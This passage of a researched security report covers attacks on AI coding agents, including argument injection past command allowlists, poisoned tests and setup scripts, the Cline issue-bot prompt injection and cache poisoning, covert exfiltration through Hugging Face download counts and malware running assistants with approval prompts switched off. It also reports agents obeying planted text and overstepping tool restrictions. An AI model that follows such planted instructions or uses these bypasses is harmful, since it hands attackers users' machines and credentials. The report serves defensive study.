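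However, the method misses some faults. It mainly looks for file contents in a tool's response, so it can overlook a tool that silently overwrites a file. In a separate trial, the researchers used a project identifier to write a file outside the storage folder of a server called mcp-architect. The method also tests only call sequences that the researchers specify in advance, such as staging followed by a diff, so it would not discover a combination like Cyata's.

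Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about the 13 reports. In their abstract, they count two CVEs in the Git server among the 13, but in their introduction, they describe 13 findings in addition to those CVEs. The introduction's version fits better, because they say that fixes or CVE identifiers were still pending for all 13, and the Git flaws already had both. If that version is correct, developers had not yet confirmed any of the 13 with a fix or a CVE when the study closed. Eleven of the reports do cite code or settings as evidence of what the developer intended, so they depend less on an inferred boundary.

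### A declared file scope for each tool

Individual developers can fix their own path checks, and Huang and colleagues suggest that toolkits for building Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers include a ready-made one. Tool definitions in the MCP specification currently have no field for the files a tool may access, so they also propose adding one that lists what each tool needs to read and write. The application could show this list to the user before approval and then enforce it on the server.

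The second step matters more, as an earlier feature of the protocol shows. *Roots* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes how an application can tell a server which folders are relevant to a task. These "roots" are guidance that the protocol does not enforce. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposed retiring the feature because few applications or servers used it and servers did not have to respect it. The protocol's maintainers agreed and announced the retirement on 28 July, with at least twelve months before removal (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

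Developers who used roots should now pass folders as tool arguments or set them in the server's configuration. The configuration is much safer because the model fills in the arguments, so planted text that can change which file a tool opens can probably change the permitted folder too.

In their post for the Model Context Protocol, Hungerford and colleagues suggest asking whether a proposed label is a hint or a contract. They argue that a label that is useful only when true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. A file scope is such a label, because without enforcement a server could declare one folder and read the whole disk. With enforcement, a server that declared too little would fail to open files outside its declared scope. A server that declared too much would still need the user's approval, which people often give without reading.

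Enforcing a separate scope for each tool is harder than declaring it. An MCP server usually runs all its tools in one process, and an ordinary sandbox restricts the whole process. If one tool needs the project folder and another needs the user's documents, the sandbox has to allow access to both, and either tool can then reach both. Huang and colleagues avoided this difficulty because each of their tests exercised one tool or one short sequence. An application in daily use would have to run the tools separately or change the limits between calls.

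*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) sets permissions for each server instead. The developer declares general needs, such as reading files, and the user supplies the specific folder when the server starts. A container, which isolates the server from the rest of the machine, then enforces these permissions without any change to the server's code. The researchers generated declarations for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers for review. The developers who replied judged 80.9% correct as they stood.

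That result is encouraging for general declarations, but it doesn't show that software can infer the right folders, which the proposal by Huang and colleagues would require. It is much easier to tell from source code that a server reads files than to tell which files a particular user wants it to read. Bühler and colleagues leave that decision to the user, who then has to give another approval.

A file scope would have stopped the staging attack if it covered only the project and the server's libraries. The scope would not protect a password stored inside the project folder, because the tool is allowed to read that file and another tool could send it out. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes rules about where information comes from and where it goes, whichever tools the agent uses. For example, a rule could allow an agent to read local files but not to write to outside networks. Such rules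 address combinations of tools, which separate scopes for each tool cannot do.

For now the file scope is only a suggestion in a research paper. The Model Context Protocol group that discusses tool labels lists four draft proposals on its initial agenda, and none of their titles refers to file scope. The group can only recommend changes, which then go through the protocol's formal proposal process. The protocol lets tools carry custom fields, so a developer who controls both the server and the application could try the idea sooner, but other applications would ignore the field unless they were programmed to read it.

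## Coding agents that run commands from unfamiliar repositories

Declaring which files a tool may access suits a tool with one narrow job, but most coding agents also have a command line, which can start any program installed on the machine. Vendors try to limit the risk by approving some programs in advance and asking the user about the rest.

### Why vendors approve programs in advance

A programmer's computer already has fast, well-tested programs for finding files, searching text and reading a project's history. In Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published in October 2025, the security company explains that vendors let agents call these programs because writing their own versions would take longer and produce slower, less reliable tools. ("RCE" is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of his choice on someone else's machine.)

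An agent may search a project dozens of times during one task, and few users would tolerate having to approve each search. Vendors therefore keep an allowlist of commands that the agent may run without asking. A typical list includes Git and programs that search or display files. It leaves out command interpreters, which can run anything, and programs that download files from the web.

In a simplified example from Trail of Bits, the application checks only whether the program's name is on a list of permitted programs. Most applications also start the program directly instead of through a command interpreter, so an attacker can't attach a second command to a permitted one.

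### A permitted program with other options

An allowlist of program names works only if a program's name determines what the program will do. Many common programs have options that greatly change what they do. Some file-search programs, for example, can start another program for each file they find.

In argument injection, an attacker supplies text that a program treats as an option. This flaw in the diff tool of Anthropic's Git server let attackers overwrite files. If a coding agent has an allowlist of programs, an attacker can use an option of a permitted program to start another program that isn't on the list. The application runs the command without asking for approval because the program name it checked is on the list.

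The allowlist therefore limits which program the agent can start, but not what that program does once it is running. To block every dangerous use by filtering, a vendor would have to know every dangerous option of every listed program, and common utilities have hundreds of options between them. Security specialists maintain public catalogues of hundreds of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse in this way.

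Trail of Bits used argument injection to run code through three popular agents. It did not name the agents because their vendors were still dealing with its reports. Each attack needed only one message to the agent and triggered no approval prompt.

The first agent had a broad allowlist that included the Go programming language's test command, which has an option to run the tests through another program. The researchers' message described using this option as their team's usual way of testing. The agent used it to start a command interpreter, which downloaded and ran more code. Neither the interpreter nor the download program was on the allowlist.

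The second agent's vendor had been more careful. It used a shorter list, blocked well-known dangerous options with filters, and required the agent to ask before creating a file. But the filters did not cover two of the listed programs. The researchers wrote a file using an option of a Git command that displays past changes, then ran the file using an option of a text-search program. The file connected two permitted operations, as in Cyata's attack with Git filters.

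The third agent had no general command line for this purpose. Each tool had its own code to check the model's input and build the command from it. Trail of Bits calls this arrangement a facade. The file-search tool added the model's search term to the command without marking it as a search term. The researchers asked the agent to create a small program and then search for a term written like a command-line option. The model requested an ordinary search, but the tool built a command that ran the new program.

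The researchers typed these messages themselves, which makes them direct prompt injections. They say the same text also works from code comments, repositories and log output, but their published examples do not show this, and they give no attack success rate. They believe the fault is common in products that run commands. Three agents are too few to establish that, though Trail of Bits also cites earlier reports of similar flaws in Amazon Q, Claude Code and Cursor.

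### Separating arguments from options

Many command-line programs treat everything after a special marker as data, even if it looks like an option. If the third agent's search tool had put this marker before the model's text, the program would have searched for that text and probably found nothing. This fix resembles the parameterised queries used to prevent SQL injection.

The marker works only if the application knows which part of a command is data. In the first two agents, the model also wrote the options, so there was no fixed place for the marker. Trail of Bits advises vendors of such agents to build commands through a facade or cut the allowlist drastically. It calls an allowlist without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed" and puts sandboxing first among its recommendations, because a sandbox restricts whatever program eventually runs. It also advises vendors to log every command and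 to involve the user again when a chain of calls looks suspicious.

Even perfect control of the options would leave a large gap, because the first agent could run a project's tests without asking. Tests are programs, so running them in an unfamiliar repository means running a stranger's code.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how often this matters. They planted code that steals a secret in copies of 20 real open-source projects, then gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.4, four kinds of task. An attack succeeded if the secret reached a server that the researchers had set up to receive it. With about 480 runs for each task, the attack success rates were:

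| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The agent also warned the user less often when running tests than when installing the project. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat test files as part of the tooling and don't inspect them. Running tests was also the riskiest task when the researchers tried a newer model, GPT-5.5, and two other agents, OpenCode and Claude Code.

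In some runs, the agent had security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. It gave more warnings in these runs, but the attack success rate did not clearly fall, often because the warning came after the planted code had run. The attacks in these tests required no unusual option and little persuasion of the agent, because the user had asked for a task that normally involves running the project's code.

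### A setup error that opened a shell

Setup instructions give an attacker a similar opening. On 25 June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, published a demonstration against Claude Code, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026). It describes a repository that appears to hold a tool for deploying software. The documentation tells new users to install some packages and then run an initialisation command. Like plenty of legitimate software, the tool doesn't work until someone runs that command, and it displays an error that names the command.

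The developer in the demonstration gave Claude Code a link to the repository and asked it to get the project running. The agent installed the packages, tried the software and got the error. It then ran the command recommended in the error message, which started a setup script. The script looked up a record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into addresses, and executed the text in it. A domain's owner can store any text in such a record, and executing this text opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine through which the attacker could enter commands.

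The attacker now had the developer's permissions. He could read the access keys in environment variables and install a way to return after the connection closed. The developer saw two lines of output, which reported that the platform was initialising and the environment was ready.

Hall and Engelbrecht show that the attack can work. They do not give the model version, the approval settings or the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell from their demonstration how often it would succeed.

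### What each check could see

The repository's setup script openly fetched text from an outside domain and ran it as a command. The text that opened the shell existed only in the DNS record, so the attacker could replace it at any time without changing the repository. According to Hall and Engelbrecht, the repository contained no malicious code and every file in it would pass review. They are right that the text itself wasn't there to review, but a reviewer could have recognized the danger without knowing what the text would be, because running it at all gives the domain's owner control of the machine. A hurried reviewer might still miss the line, since the script is short and resembles routine setup.

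A scanner that searches for known malicious code would find none in this repository. Hall and Engelbrecht expect static analysis, which examines code without running it, to show only a DNS lookup. A tool with a rule against executing downloaded text could flag the script. Hall and Engelbrecht do not report trying any particular scanner.

They also argue that network monitoring would miss the attack because the name lookup would look like thousands of others. But the lookup was only the first half of the attack. The reverse shell then connected to the attacker's server, and a firewall that allowed only approved destinations would have blocked that connection.

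The agent had the documentation, the error message and the name of the command in its text. It could have examined the harmful text before running it by opening the script and looking up the record, although Hall and Engelbrecht write that it had no chance to do so. Agents sometimes make such checks unprompted. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave agents projects whose setup instructions led to untrusted packages. In some runs, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 downloaded a package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that collected secrets, and refused to continue.

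Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything those scripts fetch. Showing the script would have exposed the suspicious line, but it is harder to show what the script fetches, because the attacker can change the record after the user reads it and before the script runs. The application would have to ensure that the script executed exactly the text the user had approved.

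### Whether a careless developer would have done the same

Nothing in 0DIN's repository was addressed specifically to an AI system. A developer who followed the documentation by hand would have opened the same reverse shell, so one could argue that the agent is incidental and the fault lies in running a stranger's code.

There is good evidence that people are careless about running code from unfamiliar repositories. Bagmar and Saraf found a misspelled name for tqdm, a popular Python package, in more than 960 dependency lists on GitHub, and anyone who installs from those lists gets whatever the owner of the misspelled name has published. They also cite research showing that developers judge packages by reputation instead of reading the code. Some repositories contain settings that run commands as soon as someone opens the folder. SafeDep, a software supply-chain security company, reports in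 *Config Files That Run Code* that most of these commands run after a single trust prompt, which developers click through without reading.

Having an agent run a setup script doesn't change what the script does or what the developer's account can reach. The precautions are also the same as when the developer runs it by hand. They include reading strangers' setup scripts before running them and keeping valuable access keys off the machine that runs them.

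Bagmar and Saraf argue that the agent removes the brief pause before a person presses Enter, when they might notice a strange address or a misspelled name. This is plausible, but they tested only agents, so they did not measure how often the pause helps. Zhu and colleagues had no human group either, and their 45.5% rate might even be lower than the rate for developers who simply ran the poisoned tests.

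The closest comparison with people is a study by Singla and colleagues, which Bagmar and Saraf cite. Across 117,062 dependency changes, agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time and humans 1.64%. The difference is modest, and it concerns which versions they chose, not whether they obeyed a stranger's instructions.

Bagmar and Saraf's tests of nine combinations of a model and the application around it show that the model alone does not determine whether an agent will catch an untrusted package server. When the setup instructions pointed to such a server at a local address, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the problem in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only nine of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the server was on the public internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of ten runs in Claude Code but in all ten in Copilot CLI. The researchers attribute the first difference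 to a checkpoint in Claude Code before commands run, and the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's instructions to the model.

Unlike careless people, agents also have relevant knowledge that they don't apply. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, all nine combinations installed package versions with published vulnerabilities in every run, although the models could describe those vulnerabilities when asked. In a separate test of one such version, an instruction to check for known vulnerabilities raised Sonnet's refusals from two in ten to ten in ten. Instructions to check names and sources had no such effect on vulnerable versions, so a warning seems to help only with the danger it covers.

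One of Bagmar and Saraf's tests closely resembles 0DIN's demonstration. An error message recommended a package that appeared nowhere in the project's installation instructions, and no agent installed it in any of 90 runs. This is partly because the error never appeared in many of the Codex runs. When it did appear, the agents noticed that the project's other files did not support the recommendation. In 0DIN's demonstration, the documentation and error message recommended the same command, but their agreement was not evidence that the command was safe, because the attacker had written both. Bagmar and Saraf also propose automatically checking package names, sources and versions before installation. This would probably not have stopped 0DIN's attack, because the harmful step was a script in the repository itself.

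A developer who only reads a stranger's code is safe, even if careless, but an agent with a command line may run the code while reviewing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a July 2026 demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, in which planted text led Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's code when the user had asked only for a security review. When the agent is an automated repository bot, no developer is present to stop a command before it runs.

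### A real attack through project files

The attacks by Trail of Bits, 0DIN and the AI Now Institute were all demonstrations, and none of the three organisations reported a victim. The title of the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, could easily mislead readers, and the full version adds "to Compromise Developer Machines". The summary beneath it correctly describes 0DIN's work as a demonstration, and Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* calls that work a proof of concept.

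Criminals did carry out a related attack that month. The Miasma worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, used stolen login tokens to add itself to other people's repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes one set of changes, labelled as a routine update, that added a program to steal login credentials. The changes also set up several developer tools to start the program, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, and the code editors Cursor and VS Code.

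SafeDep searched GitHub on 11 June and still found the live program in 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts (*Miasma Worm*). Constantin (2026) reported in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that GitHub had disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories. The worm may not have infected all of them.

Most of these launches did not require manipulating a model. Claude Code, for example, can run a command from a project's settings when a session starts, before the model has read anything. The worm's files for Cursor, however, contained a prompt injection that presented the malicious step as required project setup, according to the German news article *Miasma-Wurm*. Attackers have therefore used much the same pretext as 0DIN against real developers, although there is no count of how many agents followed the instruction. Unlike 0DIN's repository,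 the infected ones contained the malicious program itself, which a scanner could detect.

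## The Cline issue bot and the unauthorised software release

Some software projects run a coding agent that starts whenever a stranger posts a message, without a developer present. Cline, an open-source coding agent, had such a bot from December 2025 to February 2026. During that time, anyone with a GitHub account could have used the bot to reach the credentials Cline uses to publish its software. Someone obtained one of those credentials and used it on 17 February to publish a version of Cline that installed another program on users' machines.

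### Workflows, caches and publishing tokens

A workflow is a script that a code-hosting site runs automatically, at a set time or when something happens in a repository, such as someone filing a bug report. GitHub Actions, GitHub's workflow service, starts a temporary machine for each run, carries out the steps in the script and then discards the machine. Projects use workflows to test changes and to build and publish new versions.

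A typical build needs many packages written by other people. To save time, a build cache keeps copies so that later runs don't have to download them again. Each cache entry has a name, called a key, which a workflow usually derives from its list of required packages. A later run with the same list looks up the same key and restores whatever is stored under it.

A project publishes a new version by uploading it to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript packages or the VS Code Marketplace for extensions to that code editor. The registry identifies the publisher by a secret string called a token, and anyone who has the token can publish under the project's name until someone revokes it. Many users' machines install new versions automatically, so a thief with a publishing token can reach far more computers than he could by attacking them one at a time.

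### A bot that anyone could start

On GitHub, users report faults and request features by opening an issue, a public post with a title and a description. Sorting new issues, called triage, takes up a lot of maintainers' time. Cline added a workflow on 21 December 2025 to triage issues with Anthropic's model Claude, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026). The workflow used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for running Claude Code inside GitHub workflows.

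Cline had configured its issue bot to accept users without write access to the repository, so any GitHub user could start the bot by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into the model's prompt. The bot could run commands, read, write and edit files, and fetch web pages.

The maintainers had limited the workflow's GitHub permissions so that it could read the code and write on issues, but not change the code. The only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's paid model service. Anyone reviewing this workflow alone would have found a moderate risk, because the serious danger came from what it shared with other workflows.

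### From an issue title to a publishing token

Security researcher Adnan Khan described that danger in *Clinejection*, which sets out a five-step attack. At each step, the attacker uses a feature that works as its designers intended.

1. *The title.* Anyone may open an issue, and a triage bot has to read what people write. But the workflow put the title into the same text as the maintainers' instructions, with no boundary that the model was bound to respect. Khan's test title imitated an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing.
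2. *The command.* Installing packages is routine work for a coding agent. The package in Khan's test appeared to come from Cline's own repository, but an attacker could make that address point to his own modified copy. A script in the package ran during installation, before the model could inspect it. A bot that labels and answers issues has no need to start programs, yet Cline had not separated the two powers.
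3. *The shared cache.* The attacker's code now ran on a temporary machine with few permissions. However, any workflow on the repository's main branch can write to that branch's cache, even if its script never mentions caching. The bot that handled strangers' text therefore shared a cache with the workflows that published releases. Existing entries cannot be overwritten, and the bot had no permission to delete them, but GitHub removes the least recently used entries once a cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until the real entries disappeared, then store his own under the vacant keys.
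4. *The release workflow.* Each night at about 2 a.m. UTC, Cline built and published a test version. To save time, the nightly workflow restored packages from the cache. It matched the key but did not check which workflow had written the entry, so the attacker's code would run beside the publishing tokens. Cline's workflow for production releases did not use the cache.
5. *The publishing token.* The stolen tokens would be those for nightly versions, but they worked for production versions too. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, another registry of editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published both kinds of version under one identity. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both.

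The third link had recently become much easier. Until 20 November 2025, GitHub removed surplus cache entries only once every 24 hours. After that date it removed them immediately, so an attacker could flood the cache and replace its entries within minutes, in a single run of the bot. In December, Khan added this method to Cacheract, a tool he had already published to demonstrate cache attacks.

Khan reproduced the first two steps in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own model key. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's public workflow files and the registries' rules, and he had used the cache technique successfully in reports to other projects. Rizwan describes the same route through the cache and credits Khan's analysis of it. The chain is therefore well supported,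 although Khan did not run all of it against Cline.

The issue bot's access to the cache is an example of ambient authority. GitHub gives this access to every workflow on the main branch, so the bot could alter what went into a release even though nobody at Cline had decided that it should. Restricting the bot's GitHub permissions did not remove this access.

Rizwan concludes that giving a model a command line while it processes untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is a sound assumption for designers, although a model may refuse some requests that a command interpreter would carry out. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, research by the company Aikido Security that was public before Khan's disclosure, reports the same pattern at five or more Fortune 500 companies and in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI.

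### The report, the disclosure and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by e-mail. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January and sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January. His last e-mail, on 7 February, received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after his first report.

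Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension registries, but on npm somebody deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline's staff checked their work on npm's page for the organisation's tokens. The page listed no active tokens, but it did not show the exposed one.

The next day an anonymous correspondent contacted Khan and said he had working credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. It had also audited the releases published between 21 December and 9 February, including 41 versions on npm, and found none that were unauthorised. However, a stolen token can still work even if every past release is genuine, so checking whether it does requires testing the token itself.

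At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records the release. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and, according to a message it sent Khan, marked the unauthorised one as deprecated at 11:30. The exposure lasted about eight hours. The release did not affect Cline's editor extensions, which it distributes separately.

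A week earlier, Cline had told Khan that its production release workflows required a maintainer's approval, which helped reduce the exposure. But someone with the token can bypass the workflow, and therefore the approval, by uploading a package directly to the registry.

### What the release installed

Cline compared version 2.3.0 with the previous release file by file. The program was byte-for-byte identical. The only differences were the version number and an added instruction that ran during installation and installed the latest version of OpenClaw for the whole machine. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. The Hacker News (2026) described it as exceedingly popular at the time.

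Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software, that no malicious code reached users and that the installation posed no security risk. The file comparison supports the first two claims for Cline's own package. The third is too generous, because an autonomous agent is a powerful program to have on a computer whose owner doesn't know it is there, and the added instruction fetched whatever version was newest. However, the instruction only installed OpenClaw and did not start it. Cline's users were lucky that the token's holder chose OpenClaw, since the same token would have let him distribute a program that steals passwords.

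Nobody has publicly established why he chose it. He may have wanted to embarrass Cline, promote OpenClaw or prove that the token still worked.

The release was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. The number of compromised machines could be lower, because registries also count downloads by automated builds, security scanners and mirror sites, and one machine may download a package several times. Some users also configure npm not to run installation scripts, which would have stopped the release from installing OpenClaw. The number could also be higher, because a company that keeps its own copies of packages can install them on many machines after a single download. Microsoft noticed an increase in OpenClaw installations that day, which suggests that the instruction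 worked on a fair number of computers but does not show how many.

Rizwan also says that nobody accessed or copied user data. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that Cline said it had found no evidence that user data was exposed. This more cautious wording is better because Cline could inspect the package but not every computer that installed it.

### How the token was stolen

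Cline removed the bot on 9 February, before the unauthorised release, so if the thief used the bot, he did so earlier and kept the token. Many accounts present Khan's attack chain as what happened. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), for example, states that eight days after the disclosure an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" to publish the release, which cannot be literally true.

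He probably used it. In Cline's public records, Khan found several failed nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February in which a clean-up step had ended with no output. This almost never happens in normal use but does happen when Cacheract malfunctions. The cached packages also seemed to lack the files the build expected. The anonymous message of 10 February is also consistent with this, since its claim about npm turned out to be true, but its claim about OpenVSX conflicts with Cline's account that the OpenVSX token had been replaced the day before.

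None of this shows how anyone gained access. Khan says it is unclear whether whoever tampered with the cache got in through the issue bot, though he calls that the most obvious path. He writes that the person who published version 2.3.0 "presumably" exploited the same issue. In the postmortem, Rizwan explains how the bot exposed the token and how a third party used it, but he never says that the third party got it from the bot. Neither of them identifies an issue whose title contained the attack. The sender of the message, the person who tampered with the cache and the publisher of the release may or may not be the same person.

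Khan's article is very unlikely to have enabled the theft. The failed nightly runs came at least six days before it was published, and Cline closed the route within half an hour of publication. An attacker working from the article would have had to poison the cache in that half-hour, and the next nightly run would still have had to use it, but Cline also removed the cache from its publishing workflows that day.

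The bot created a route to the token, and an unauthorised person had the token, which still worked because Cline had deleted a different one. That mistake had nothing to do with AI. If Cline had revoked the right token on 9 February, the release of 17 February could not have happened the way it did, even with the bot reading issue titles. Attackers can also steal a publishing token through a workflow without using a language model, as happened to the build tool Nx in August 2025.

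### Cline's remedies

Cline removed the AI triage workflows. It says that any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no command line. It also stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, as Khan had recommended. Removing the caches blocks the third step of the attack even if a later bot is easy to manipulate, but adds a few minutes to build time.

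The largest change is that Cline no longer keeps a long-lived npm token, which somebody could steal and use weeks later. Its release workflow now proves its identity to npm each time it publishes, and each version carries a signed statement linking it to the workflow run and exact source code that produced it. Anyone can check this statement, so a package uploaded from elsewhere would stand out. An attacker who ran code inside the release workflow might still be able to publish during that run, so the cache rule remains necessary.

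After revoking a credential, staff now test it to confirm that it no longer works, instead of checking a management page. Cline was also setting deadlines for responding to security reports. These would matter as much as any of the technical measures, because Khan's report had described the whole problem more than five weeks before anyone acted on it.

Rizwan's list does not include Khan's advice that Cline publish nightly versions under a separate name and publisher, so that credentials for test versions could not affect ordinary users. Without that separation, the nightly workflow remains as sensitive as the production workflow and needs the same protection.

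### Flaws in the vendors' own workflows

A triage bot that can only read may still leak what it reads, because its replies are public. Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds agents for automated security testing, showed how in research he presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He attacked workflows built on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own repositories, with the vendors' default configurations. The Claude Code workflow used Claude Code Action, which Cline's bot also used.

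Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), an interview with Meged, describes the basic sequence. A bot reads a tidy bug report and takes commands from it. The harness, which is the application around the model, approves the commands because they only read data. The bot then posts their output on the public thread. Meged argues that neither decision is wrong alone, but together they publish whatever the commands can read.

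*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that, with Claude Code, an issue containing a prompt injection led to code execution on the machine running the workflow. An attacker could then read any file and steal credentials for GitHub and for Anthropic's model service. Anthropic patched each flaw Meged reported and paid a bounty for it, but he then found another way through. Each patch closed the original hole, and he could also see from it where the new boundary lay.

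One of the later findings became CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code has a list of websites from which it may fetch pages without asking, and this included the whole of huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models. According to the official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), this approval overrode restrictions that a user had placed on the agent's tools. Hugging Face publishes download counts for each repository. A manipulated agent could therefore encode a secret in its choice of which of the attacker's files to fetch, and the attacker could recover it from the counts without the agent ever contacting a server he owned.

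Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. The CVE record, published on 23 June, rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.0 out of 10, and CISA's entry of the same day lists exploitation as "none". The rating and the exploitation status apply only to this one way of getting data out. Underhill's summary table places the CVE beside code execution and credential theft, so readers could think the medium score covers everything Novee found in Claude Code.

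Meged ran Gemini CLI in the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for workflows that process untrusted text. The operator had restricted what the agent could run, but the software did not enforce the restriction when it executed the command. *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that an attacker could have taken a GitHub token from the process that started the agent and used it to alter Gemini CLI's main repository. Malicious code could then have spread to every organisation that installed the program, much as a malicious Cline release would have.

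In an advisory of 24 April, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Google rated the problem 10.0, the highest possible severity. The advisory text in Corgea's *Gemini CLI* describes a second weakness, which was that Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in, and loaded settings from it, when it ran without a person present. Google tightened the tool restrictions and the handling of trust, and warned that the change might break some existing workflows. That is a real problem for users, but a default that trusts every folder is hard to defend in a workflow that strangers can trigger. Google has since deprecated Gemini CLI, and Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that it did so without patching a separate flaw in how the program installs plug-ins.

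OpenAI's Codex agent runs in a sandbox that protects certain files from changes. It reads standing instructions from a file named AGENTS.md, and Novee found that a manipulated agent could write to that file. If several stages of a workflow share a folder, text planted during one stage could then direct the agent in all later stages. Mynavi News attributes this to an error in the rule that decides which files are read-only.

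OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Mynavi News reports that all the flaws were fixed before Novee published them, but Underhill describes OpenAI's fix as a change to its workflows and documentation, and warns that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Those organisations would have to separate their own stages. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) implies that Meged stole secrets from all three vendors, but Underhill and Mynavi News report credential theft only for Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

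These were demonstrations by a researcher, Meged, who reported what he found but gives no attack success rate. They are still stronger evidence than a test on an invented project, because they used real workflows that experienced vendors had set up and defended. Meged argues that harnesses classify a command, website or file as safe early on, and later stages rely on that classification without checking whether it still holds. He wants each stage to check again at the point of use. Cline's nightly workflow had the same kind of flaw, because it used a cache entry whose key matched without further checks, although that happened in GitHub's caching service and not in the agent's harness.

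He advises teams that run such agents to trace everything the agent can produce or alter until it reaches a stage with different privileges. At Cline, this would have meant tracing a cache that did not appear in the bot's configuration.

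## The Nx malware that prompted installed AI assistants

Nx is a tool for testing and building large JavaScript projects, and developers download it several million times a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release versions of Nx that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. The malware also looked for three command-line AI assistants (Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q) and told any it found to list files that might hold secrets.

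### How the malware reached developers

The attacker got in through a flaw similar to the one in Cline's bot. On 21 August the Nx team added a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests (proposed code changes). According to the maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces, the workflow pasted each title into a command, so any commands in the title would run. Adnan Khan, who later reported the Cline flaw, posted about this one on X the same evening. The team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, but it remained on an older branch, and on 24 August the attacker aimed a pull request there. The workflow could not read the publishing token, but it could start the release workflow, and the attacker used a modified copy of the release workflow to send himself the token.

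The first malicious version appeared at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on 26 August, and npm removed most of the malicious packages at 10:44 p.m. Kurmi (2025) writes in *s1ngularity* that the attack lasted five hours and 20 minutes, which includes the time until Nx's owner revoked the compromised access.

Some victims had no project that used Nx. According to the advisory, the VS Code extension Nx Console installed the latest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware.

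Each package contained a script that ran during installation, but only on macOS and Linux. It copied the machine's environment variables, the user's GitHub token and the settings file in which npm keeps login tokens. It then prompted the assistants, created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded everything there. It also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Anyone could download the repositories for about eight hours before GitHub disabled them, according to *s1ngularity* (2025), an early report from the cloud security company Wiz.

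### A prompt from a program already on the machine

The Nx attacker's malware was running under the developer's account, so it started the assistant itself and supplied the whole request. The attacker had no need to hide an instruction in a document, unlike the stranger who posted Maria's bug report. This is direct rather than indirect prompt injection, although there was no legitimate task for the attacker's text to displace.

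The malware also started each assistant with an option that switches off its requests for permission. Vendors offer such options for automated jobs, where nobody is present to answer. Any program running under the user's account can use them too, so approval prompts are a weak defence against malware already running on the machine. The prompts did occasionally get in the way, and Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a later analysis of the stolen data, lists cases in which Claude Code required approval for the option itself.

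The assistant was also not a confused deputy, at least for files, because the malware could already open the same ones. The script itself later opened the files on the assistants' lists, which it could not have done without that access. Kurmi nevertheless writes that the malware used the assistants to try to bypass traditional security boundaries.

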